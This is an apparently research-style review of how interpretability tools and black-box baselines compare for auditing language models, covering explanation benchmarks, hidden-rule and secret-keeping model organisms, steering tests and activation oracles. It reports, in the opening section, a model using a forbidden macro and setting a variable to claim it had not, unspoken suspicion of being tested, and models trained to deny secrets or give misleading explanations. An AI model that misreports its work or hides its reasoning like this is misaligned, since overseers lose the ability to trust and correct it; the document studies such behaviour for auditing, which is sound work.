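The question matters in practice because Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, the model used a macro after being told not to, and set a variable in its code to indicate that it had used none. The NLA text described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about misleading one.

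Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, think such readings may still have value. Most behaviour in CHIVE is simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model trying to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly. System cards also often make claims about what a model believed, rather than about what would have happened with a different prompt.

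However, claims about belief often matter because of what they imply about causes. A claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as no more than "suggestive evidence" for now. They also point out that most case studies in system cards do not report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

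In a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Samuel Marks calls the benchmark a fair test and the result a reason to think less of the tools. But he expects interpretability to be most useful where changing the prompt is impractical. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects a test, and it is very hard to build a scenario that convinces the model it could really kill someone.

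Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for unspoken suspicion of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. They found signs of it in 4% of ordinary coding transcripts. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs of it in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. They tried making the prompts more realistic in 11 evaluations, and the measured rate didn't increase in any of them. This is decent evidence that NLAs can detect the suspicion, but it doesn't show that the suspicion changed what the model did. Marks's reply is reasonable, but it places the tools' main value where that value is hardest to check.

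### From planted hints to ordinary questions

A similar contrast appears in work on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This reasoning often omits what influenced the model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that would let another model, the simulator, predict their answers to changed questions.

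In one setting, the questions included a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and the simulator had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without it. Training improved the simulator's score by about 35 points. In a broader setting, a language model changed the questions in more varied ways, such as asking about a different entity or replacing "most" with "least". Training improved the score there by about 2 points.

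The two numbers are on different scales. The hint score is a geometric mean:

G-mean = √(share of swayed answers caught × share of unswayed answers correctly cleared)

The broader setting uses ordinary accuracy. On one dataset of logic problems, training raised the share of swayed answers caught from 12% to 87%. If hints swayed 16% of answers, as new hints did on a general-knowledge test, this 75-point rise would add only 0.16 × 75, or 12 points, to accuracy. That is still well above 2 points, but much closer to it than 75 is. Hase and Potts also made the broader questions difficult on purpose, by choosing ones that the simulator and the model would answer differently.

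The small gain is also not a direct measurement of transfer, because Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings. They saw no transfer from one to the other, and the gain was small even with training aimed at the broader setting. On two of the broader setting's four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from more informative reasoning. They also tested a training method, not a tool for reading activations, so their results support the general worry about narrow tests but don't show that any ranking changed.

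Generalisation in the other direction looks better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on claims from CHIVE, then asked it whether removing a user's stated opinion would change its answer. Its accuracy rose from 50% to about 86%, although its training included no examples aimed at this task. On exam questions with planted hints, accuracy rose to 65%. Varied, unplanted behaviour may be a better source of training data as well as a harder test.

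### Nine tasks on chains of thought

The nine tasks in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, released by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues in March 2026, provide clearer evidence that the ranking of methods can change. Some tasks involve an added hint, but nobody trained the behaviour into the models. One task is to tell whether Qwen3-32B is about to stop reasoning. To label each test case, the team ran the model 50 times from the same point, and they kept only cases where at least 45 runs agreed.

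The study compared probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, with a classifier based on word frequencies and with GPT-5.2 reading the text. The main score multiplies the share of positive cases identified by the share of negative cases identified, so random guessing gives 0.25. Each method was tested on familiar data and on data from a different domain.

On the task of detecting whether a professor's hint had swayed the model, the order changed between the two:

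| Method | Familiar questions | Physical reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Probe with attention | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The second column is based on only 20 questions, so the exact scores are uncertain. The ranking of methods also varied between tasks. The word-frequency classifier was among the methods whose scores fell most here, but it held up best on a closely related task about deferring to a user's opinion. Probes easily beat GPT-5.2 at predicting when reasoning would stop, but GPT-5.2 beat most of them at judging whether a chain of thought was unusually long.

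Some of this instability comes from the threshold each method uses to separate yes from no. Ivanova and colleagues set these thresholds on separate validation data, and the thresholds often carried over badly. When deciding whether reasoning was about to stop, GPT-5.2 answered yes in over 90% of cases in some settings, although yes was correct in only half. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, varied less within each task, but no method led throughout on that measure either.

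A later paper on the same tasks, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026), added human reviewers and an agent with interpretability tools. Classifiers, the agent and language-model readers each did best on different tasks. The paper also combined methods, selecting them on familiar data and scoring the combination on unfamiliar data. The combination beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks, so results on familiar data were still some guide to which methods to use. However, the reviewers were easy to beat, since they often did no better than chance.

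## Does the black-box baseline decide which tools look useful?

A weak baseline, like those human reviewers, can make almost any tool look useful. In auditing, asking the right questions may be enough to reveal a model's behaviour. A white-box tool can then beat an investigator who never asked them, even if those questions would have revealed everything the tool found. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*.

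Model organisms also differ in how much they reveal. Among the 163 models with medical biases that Wang and colleagues audited, those that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning were easier to audit without any tool (a rank correlation of 0.79). A tool could therefore show a large uplift on one benchmark and none on another just because the models in the second reveal more without it.

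### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain from a tool. Let D be the decisions an investigator has already seen a model make, V the explanation the model gives when asked, and W the output of a white-box tool. X is a new case and Y is the model's answer to it. Write A for the highest accuracy that any predictor of Y could reach, given X and whatever stands in the brackets. Then

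0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the decisions, the explanation and the new case. The gain in accuracy is at most the square root of half this amount.

The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the more likely answer. Seeing W can shift the probability of "yes", and accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of that shift. Pinsker's inequality limits the shift to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Averaged over all cases, that divergence equals the mutual information.

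If the model's explanation states its rule in full, the investigator can already work out every answer, so I is zero and no tool can help. Otherwise the limit is loose, and it rules out a useful gain only when the tool adds almost no information. Measured in natural-logarithm units, the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 units of information, yet a tool that adds only 0.02 could raise accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

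The limit also applies only to an ideal predictor. A real investigator may do worse with a tool if the output is distracting. It may also do better with a tool that adds no information, if the output draws its attention to a pattern in D that it had missed.

### Hidden rules and three kinds of explanation

Pando is designed to hold D fixed and vary V. Its 720 models are all fine-tuned from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and each makes yes-or-no decisions using a hidden decision tree. The three scenarios are whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Every case has ten fields, five binary and five numeric. The tree uses between one and four of them, and this number is its depth.

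One of the car models uses only fuel economy to decide. In the ten examples an agent saw, the output was yes for cars with 25, 27, 29 and 30 miles per gallon and no for those with 35, 45, 55, 55, 58 and 59, so the cut-off could be anywhere between 30 and 35. The agent, which also had scores for how much each field mattered, guessed 32 and predicted 97% of the other decisions correctly. The examples alone leave some room for error even for a rule this simple, since "built in 2009 or earlier" fits eight of the ten.

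Deeper trees are much harder to infer. A tree of depth 3 has three questions on every path and eight endpoints. If all eight are equally likely, ten random examples miss any given one with probability (7/8)¹⁰, or 26%, so on average about two of the eight never come up. At depth 4, about eight of the 16 never come up.

The models differ in how they are trained to explain their answers. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a policy model that says yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Training for faithful explanations teaches it to give those three reasons after its answer, while training for misleading explanations teaches it to give the same answer but cite other fields, such as an unauthorised user and a complex request. The remaining models learn only to answer yes or no. There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and type of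 explanation, which makes 720 in total.

Every method uses the same ten decisions. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from those decisions and the output of at most one tool, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the 90 new cases. In the prefilling condition, the tool output is the model's own continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because".

### Accuracy in the three conditions

The table gives the percentage of new decisions that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models per column.

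| Added to the ten decisions | No explanations | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similar tokens | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Plain gradients and relevance patching are both gradient-based attribution methods. They estimate how strongly each input word pushes the model towards yes or no, and each field's score is the sum of its words' scores. "Similar tokens" lists the words whose representations are closest to the model's activations.

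Asking the model beats every white-box tool when explanations are faithful. When they are absent or misleading, gradient-based attribution adds about 3 to 5 points to the score from the ten decisions alone. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing do not reliably improve the score in any condition. The 90% interval for each score extends about 2 points either side, so the order of the methods in the lower half of the table means very little.

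In the faithful column, how useful relevance patching looks depends on the baseline. It is 6.4 points better than the ten decisions alone, its largest lead in any condition, but 2.4 points worse than prefilling. A benchmark that left out prefilling would therefore make relevance patching look most useful on the faithful models, even though it is least needed there.

Zhong and colleagues tested a stronger baseline that uses no explanations or other information from inside the model. Their program generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that conflict with the ten decisions, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions, ahead of plain gradients in two and level with relevance patching in the third. This is not a realistic baseline for an audit, because the program was written with the knowledge that the rule is a small tree. But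 it shows that GPT-5.1 could have made better use of the examples, so some of the gain from gradients may come from helping it do that.

Gradients look better when the score is F1 for naming the right fields, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. Without explanations, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6 to 78.4. Much of that benefit disappeared when the agent had to predict decisions, probably because an agent that knows the right fields still has to guess the cut-offs and how the fields combine. At depth 4, the agent predicted only 60.8% of decisions correctly with relevance patching, compared with 59.0% for copying the answer from the most similar example.

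The gain in Pando's bound comes from adding a tool when the investigator already has the model's explanation. Pando does not quite measure this gain, because the agents in the table receive either a tool's output or an explanation, never both. Giving GPT-5.1 both on the faithful models would be a simple extension, and would show whether gradients still help an agent that already has the explanation.

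### Which ranks change

Prefilling ranks first of eight tools when explanations are faithful but last when they are misleading, because the agent relies on the false explanations. Relevance patching ranks second with faithful explanations and first in the other two conditions. Plain gradients rank in the top three in all three conditions.

The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) across the eight rows is only 0.22 between the condition with no explanations and the one with misleading explanations. Apart from the fall in prefilling, this low correlation comes mostly from tools within a point or two of one another changing places. Gradient-based attribution beats every other white-box tool in all three conditions, so a developer choosing among white-box tools would pick it each time. But whether the developer would use a white-box tool at all would depend on the condition.

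The ranking also stayed the same when Zhong and colleagues varied the number of example decisions from 3 to 50, but the size of the gain changed. With three examples, the agent using relevance patching scored about 10 points higher than the agent without a tool where explanations were absent or misleading, and this lead shrank as examples were added. Rankings were also broadly similar across the three scenarios.

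The order of the two gradient methods is less certain. Zhong and colleagues trained more car models on two other prompt formats, which gives six more comparisons. Plain gradients did better in four of them, though never by more than 1.1 points. Relevance patching may well be better, but the safe conclusion from this evidence is that both methods beat the rest.

### What the tools pick up

Zhong and colleagues think the other white-box tools fail because they mostly reflect what the input says rather than what drives the decision. To test this, they used each tool to score each field of the car cases. For the five fields with two possible values, they then measured how much of the variation in scores came from which field was scored, and how much more came from whether the hidden rule used that field.

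| Tool | Which field it is | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Plain gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| SAE, features chosen for being distinctive | 33% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

For example, when SAE features were chosen for being distinctive, the descriptions mentioned the car's condition about 123 times on average if the rule used it and about 110 times if it did not. An agent reading this output would learn that the model represented the car's condition, which is true of every model in the set.

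The explanation fits the logit lens better than SAEs. The SAE in the accuracy table used features chosen by gradient, and its scores reflected neither the field nor the rule. Part of the logit-lens result also comes from how it was measured, since the score for a field was how strongly the lens favoured the field's name, and some names are more common words than others. Training may also matter, because when Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models, the logit lens improved most on those that recovered the most general ability.

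Zhong and colleagues also tested whether better engineering could make the weaker tools useful. They had a coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying 78 variants of the method on car models without explanations. The best variant combined relevance patching, prefilling and a list of simple candidate rules, and beat relevance patching alone by 1 or 2 points. The agent tried SAE features, attention weights and several other signals, but discarded them all. This is some evidence that poor prompts aren't the only problem, though the search started from a version that already used gradients and prefilling, which may have steered the agent towards improving those.

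### Secrets that come out when asked

In Pando the order of white-box tools mostly holds, but in an earlier benchmark it changes with the kind of secret. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word. Another follows an instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, a simple encoding. The third assumes the user is a particular gender and answers accordingly.

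A small auditor model then guessed the secret from one exchange plus the output of one tool. These are its scores when the prompt demanded the secret outright:

| Added to the exchange | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Similar tokens | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| SAE, feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
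| SAE, feature tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Prefilling | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User sampling | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

(The word and gender columns are percentages of correct guesses. The instruction column grades the best of five guesses for similarity to the truth.)

User sampling, in which the target writes the user's next message, does best in all three settings, although no method works well on the secret word. On gender, SAE descriptions score 36.5 points higher than the exchange alone, which would look like a major success in a study without prefilling. Prefilling scores another 8.5 points higher and needs no access to the model's internals. The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested on *AuditBench* likewise did best with black-box tools.

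The order of the white-box tools nearly reverses between two of the settings, with five of the six pairs changing places. On the hidden instruction, the ranking is similar tokens, SAE tokens, SAE descriptions, logit lens. On gender, it is SAE descriptions, logit lens, SAE tokens, similar tokens. As before, a rank correlation proves nothing with only four tools, but Cywiński and colleagues also tested the tools on ordinary prompts that did not ask for the secret. In both of these settings, the four tools finished in the same order as in the table. The order did change for the secret word, but there the top three tools were within about a point of one another on both kinds of prompt. The hidden instruction and gender rankings are therefore each repeatable but different from each other, as expected from a large method-by-benchmark interaction.

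The cause is harder to identify. The instruction models use Llama 3.3 70B, the gender models use Gemma 2 9B, and the auditors differ too. The kind of secret probably also matters, since a feature description can capture a broad theme like gender more easily than the particular words of an instruction.

The best method for the secret word changed between versions of the paper. The first version reported that the logit lens and SAEs worked best, but user sampling came out ahead in the revised version's detailed scores. Training in the revised version included ten turns of unrelated chat for every turn that taught a secret. A change in the training recipe may explain why user sampling now does best, but it could not fully explain why every method now scores so low.

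All these baselines are still fairly weak. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a capable auditor might uncover the secrets through an ordinary multi-turn conversation, which would make it hard to show that auditing these models requires special techniques.

### Comparing models by their outputs

A plain language-model baseline can also compete with SAEs at model diffing. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that use only the text two models produce. In the baseline, a language model lists how the two models' responses to the same prompts differ, and similar differences are grouped and summarised. In the SAE method, a separate "reader" model processes the responses, and features that are active more often on one model's responses become the candidate differences.

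Kempf and colleagues generated hypotheses from 1,000 real chatbot prompts and tested them on 500 others. They measured how often a hypothesis applied separately from how often it picked out the right model when it did. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the model gives harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts.

The two methods did about equally well on both measures and on how interesting their hypotheses were. The baseline's hypotheses were more general. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the baseline reported that one used more tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the baseline detected that the financial-advice model's responses had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Neither method has access to the internals of the models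 it compares, so this result does not count against SAEs that have such access. But it suggests that an SAE can make a method more complex without making it better.

Both methods missed the hidden assumption in one of the gender models from Cywiński and colleagues. The assumption never appeared in the model's responses to the test prompts, few of which called for it. Yet prefilling elicited the same kind of secret more than 95% of the time. Black-box baselines therefore vary widely in strength, and a study that reports beating one should specify what questions the investigator could ask.

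### Are decision trees an easy case?

A natural objection to Pando is that its rules about the fields of a table are very unlike a hidden goal. Zhong and colleagues accept that real behaviour may depend on features the input expresses only indirectly, and that success on Pando does not guarantee success elsewhere. But they argue that failures are still informative, because a tool that cannot recover a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to succeed in a real audit, which is harder.

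This reply depends on Pando being easy for the tool in question. Pando is very easy for gradient-based attribution, since every possible cause has its own words in the prompt and the agent only needs to know which ones matter. A hidden goal may have no words in the prompt, so the success of gradients on Pando may not carry over to finding hidden goals.

For the logit lens and SAEs, however, Pando may be a hard case because, as in CHIVE, every relevant concept is already in the prompt. With the secret-word models, the relevant concept is not in the prompt. When these models gave hints in response to ordinary prompts, the logit lens raised the auditor's success from 42% to 84%. Applying the lens to the original model, which had no secret, lowered success to 19%, so the improvement came from what training had added. A tool could therefore fail on Pando and still help find something that a model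 never says.

The failures are more worrying for claims about causes. Karvonen and colleagues also asked which parts of a prompt drive behaviour that nobody had planted, and SAEs did not help there either. They did not test gradient-based attribution, which is the obvious method to try next given Pando's results.

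## Does the implementation decide the order? Steering and activation oracles

A finding that SAEs did not help applies to the particular SAE, settings and scoring rule tested. These choices can affect the result as much as the method does. In *AuditBench*, for instance, plain and scaffolded text completion use the same technique but score very differently. The ranking of methods can therefore change with these choices, even on a single benchmark.

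### How AxBench scores steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. For example, the model might have to explain natural selection while conveying positive sentiment. The test covers two layers in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from automatically written labels for SAE features.

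A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. This penalises steering so strong that the model ignores the question. For each steering method and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength on five other instructions.

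The simplest supervised method, difference in means, takes the average activation on 72 texts with the concept, subtracts the average on 72 texts without it, and steers with the result. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a vector both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. The SAE method needs no examples, because it steers with the feature whose label supplied the concept. For prompting, another language model writes an instruction that tells the model to include the concept.

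*AxBench* also tests most of these methods on detection, which means telling whether a text contains the concept. These are some of the average scores:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few extra weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
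| SAE, feature chosen using the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Nine methods have scores on both detection and steering, and the rank correlation (rho) between the two rankings is only 0.33. The linear probe ranks second in detection and eighth in steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature greatly improves detection but makes steering slightly worse.

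Wu and colleagues chose training settings using ten concepts that also appear in the main test. For every method that can do both detection and steering, they kept the settings that gave the best detection. The supervised steering vector is trained only to steer, but its settings were chosen for detection, and it came last at steering. It might still have done badly with better settings, but its low score is weak evidence against the method.

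How a feature is applied also matters. The main results add the feature's direction to the model's activations. When Wu and colleagues instead clamped the feature, fixing its activation at a set value, the average SAE score fell from 0.165 to 0.088. This drop would move the SAE from third to seventh among the eight methods that steer along a single direction.

Prompting's lead is much more reliable. Prompting used one automatically written prompt per concept and had no strength setting to adjust, so extra tuning can't explain the result. On the 9B model it scored about 1.07, and no single-direction method scored above 0.63.

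### Choosing features by their effect

SAE labels usually describe the text on which a feature is active, which may differ from what the model writes when someone amplifies the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a feature active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary".

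They propose selecting features by an output score. The logit lens first gives the 20 tokens most closely associated with a feature. The model then reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature amplified. For whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest in the model's prediction, they calculate

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

and subtract the same quantity without the amplification. A feature that makes its own tokens likely gets a high score, and the calculation needs no examples of the concept. Features with high output scores are mostly in later layers and are rarely the ones whose tokens match the text that activates them.

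Arad and colleagues then returned to the 9B model in *AxBench*. They reran only the SAEs and took the other methods' scores from the original paper.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |

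The SAE score roughly tripled at both layers. At layer 31 it passed ReFT-r1, which put SAEs first among the representation-based methods. At layer 20, Arad and colleagues report that SAEs reached 90.7% of the best method's score, but this figure matches a comparison with LoRA, and the figure for ReFT-r1 is 86.7%. Prompting still scored much higher at both layers.

The second row of the table makes the new order doubtful. At layer 31, rerunning the test without selecting any features raised the SAE score from 0.140 to 0.387, three quarters of the total gain. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the increase. They rated the responses with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini.

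The order of averaging may also have raised the scores. *AxBench* takes the harmonic mean for each response, then averages over responses. Arad and colleagues describe averaging each of the three ratings over a concept's five test responses, then taking the harmonic mean. This never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one. Suppose one response gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each response scores 0, so the *AxBench* average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

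Selecting features also removes concepts from the test, because each concept is paired with one feature. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, but the other methods' scores still cover all 500. An 18% increase in ReFT-r1's score would put it back in the lead at layer 31, and the changes in judge, averaging and concepts could easily produce an increase that large.

The evidence that selection helps SAEs is stronger than the evidence that it puts them ahead of other methods. The second and third rows use the same judge and scoring rule, and selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. This comparison slightly favors selection, because Arad and colleagues report four thresholds and the headline figures use the best one.

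### Simpler labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed the labels instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. After removing rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. They steered Gemma 2 9B with these features and scored the responses by the *AxBench* rule.

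On several forums, SAEs with clamping did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model. Clamping was the operation that had performed worse in the original test. Prompting still did better than the SAEs. The paper's full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but its main comparison suggests that they roughly match one of them.

The comparison with LoRA is not like for like, because the concepts, layers and SAEs all differ and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting also scored noticeably higher with the new labels than with the old ones, probably because "baseball" is easier to write about than a typical automatic label. LoRA might well have improved for the same reason.

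However, as a control, they also steered with 100 random features under the old automatic labels, and the results were close to those Wu and colleagues had reported. The improvement therefore probably comes from the new features and labels, not from an easier judge. The gap between SAEs and prompting in conveying the concept also mostly closed. This supports *AxBench*'s own caveat that poor labels were partly to blame for the poor SAE results.

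Jørgensen and Hansen attribute some of the difference to choosing a separate steering strength for each feature, and describe *AxBench* as using one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues say in *AxBench* that they chose the strength separately for each concept. The output score also made only a modest difference in an ablation. This is roughly consistent with the results of Arad and colleagues, who found small gains at layer 31 with the same low threshold of 0.001.

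The judge is another source of error. When a feature labelled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, the judge scored the output 0 for the concept. If some methods tend to make the model express concepts indirectly, a stricter or more lenient judge could change the ranking.

### The first results for activation oracles

With activation oracles, the main choices are which activations to supply and how to read the answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h at each one:

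h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The scaling makes the added vector as long as h. The oracle learns from about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words just before or after the supplied activations. None of these activations come from a fine-tuned model, so auditing model organisms tests whether the oracle generalises.

The test covered four auditing tasks. Three use the secret-keeping models built by Cywiński and colleagues, and the fourth asks what kind of harmful advice a model was fine-tuned on. The oracle matched or beat every white-box baseline on all four, and the best baseline of any kind on three. It found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best white-box baseline, and scored 59% against 52% on the hidden instruction. (User sampling had scored 97 there.)

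The fourth task is weak evidence about which tool is better. The oracle and a tool based on Patchscope and steering both scored about 2 out of 5, which was close to the highest score available. A higher score required noticing that the model was misaligned, and most of these models behaved normally outside the subject of their training.

It is also unclear whether the oracle or the methods it was compared with had more tuning. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for the oracle on each secret-keeping task and kept the one that did better on validation data. They copied the baseline scores from the earlier paper by Cywiński and colleagues, who had optimised those baselines by hand. On the fourth task, the rival tool's steering strength was tuned over about 100 runs, while the oracle used one fixed question.

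The choice of input can matter more than any of this. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a narrower oracle, trained only on questions about system prompts. Given activations from the whole prompt, it found the secret word 4.4% of the time, about as often as the logit lens, the best earlier white-box tool. Given only the activation at the token that opens the assistant's reply, it found the word 21.6% of the time, about five times as often.

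Results also depend on which layer the activations come from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) trained an oracle for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The oracle found the secret word 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the network and 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through. In the original study, which used other models, the halfway point worked better.

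A researcher who knows the secret can try each position and layer and keep the best, but Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can't, because there are no right answers to compare with. They suggest supplying the whole sequence by default, which would have given the narrow oracle its lower score.

### Vague answers and reconstructed text

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, March 2026) tested the released oracles on a range of safety tasks. The oracles showed some signal on tasks close to their training but were of little use on the rest. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, adds that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles gave confident but made-up answers when pushed to be specific.

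Even correct answers could be misleading. Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting the words near an activation, so it may recover the surrounding text and answer from that, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. Such an oracle might do well on a benchmark yet give an auditor no information beyond what is in the transcript. The secret-word task is fairly well protected against this because the word never appears in the text, but a question about why a model changed its mind is not.

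Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, released AObench, a set of eleven evaluations designed with these complaints in mind. One evaluation gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text. An oracle that only reconstructs the tokens should give the same answer each time, while one that reads more from the activations can distinguish the cases.

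A more direct control is to train a second model on the same questions but give it the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the text model did about as well as the oracle. They do not consider the result reliable enough to be strong evidence. The experiment is worth repeating properly, because if the result held up, oracles would have no advantage on those tasks for anyone who can read the transcript.

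### One oracle, two scores

Some of the poor results came from the scoring. On a sycophancy-detection task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which is no better than chance, but an AUROC of 0.83. It almost always answered "no", yet it gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 in every sycophantic case and 0.1 in every other case. It would always answer "no" and be right half the time on a balanced test, but its probabilities would separate the two groups perfectly.

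Both numbers are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. AUROC measures how well a method orders transcripts, which is all an auditor needs to decide which to read first. If the auditor needs a yes or no, they also have to set a threshold, which requires some labelled cases. A ranking of methods should score all of them the same way, because comparing an oracle's AUROC with a rival's accuracy would be meaningless.

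On another task, the oracle has to explain why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle's explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens. The black-box baseline, in which the ordinary model reads the full text and answers the same question, scored between the two. The oracle matches this baseline at about 20 tokens, so which method ranks higher depends on how many activations the oracle receives.

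Giving the oracle more activations is reasonable, since the relevant information is probably spread over many tokens. It also gives the oracle more text to reconstruct. The baseline already has all of that text, so reconstruction alone should not put the oracle ahead, but the oracle, unlike the baseline, was trained to answer this kind of question.

The answer format can have a similar effect. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on the secret-word task, first letting each answer freely and then having it score a list of 20 candidate words. The list raised accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it for one. In free text, generic words such as "secret" had been taking probability away from the right answer. But an auditor who has a list of 20 candidates faces a much easier problem, where random guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so scores from the two formats should not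 be ranked together.

### Improvement or tuning to the test?

An improvement is more likely to be genuine if an auditor could have made it without knowing the answer. Output scores meet this condition because they need no examples of the concept. Asking an oracle the same question several times and keeping only answers that recur also meets it. When Bauer and colleagues required at least eight of ten answers to agree on the secret word, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, up from 46.6%, though only 19.4% of the cases remained. Choosing a token position by its accuracy on known secrets meets the condition only if the position also works for secrets not used to choose it.

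Testing on held-out concepts can show whether tuning has inflated a method's score. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good settings, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The best of the ten will look about 4.6 points better than it really is, and this false gain should disappear on new concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, then got broadly similar results on another layer and four more forums, which is good evidence that they did not just fit the labels they had tuned on. However, they failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its own SAEs, so the improvement may not extend beyond Gemma.

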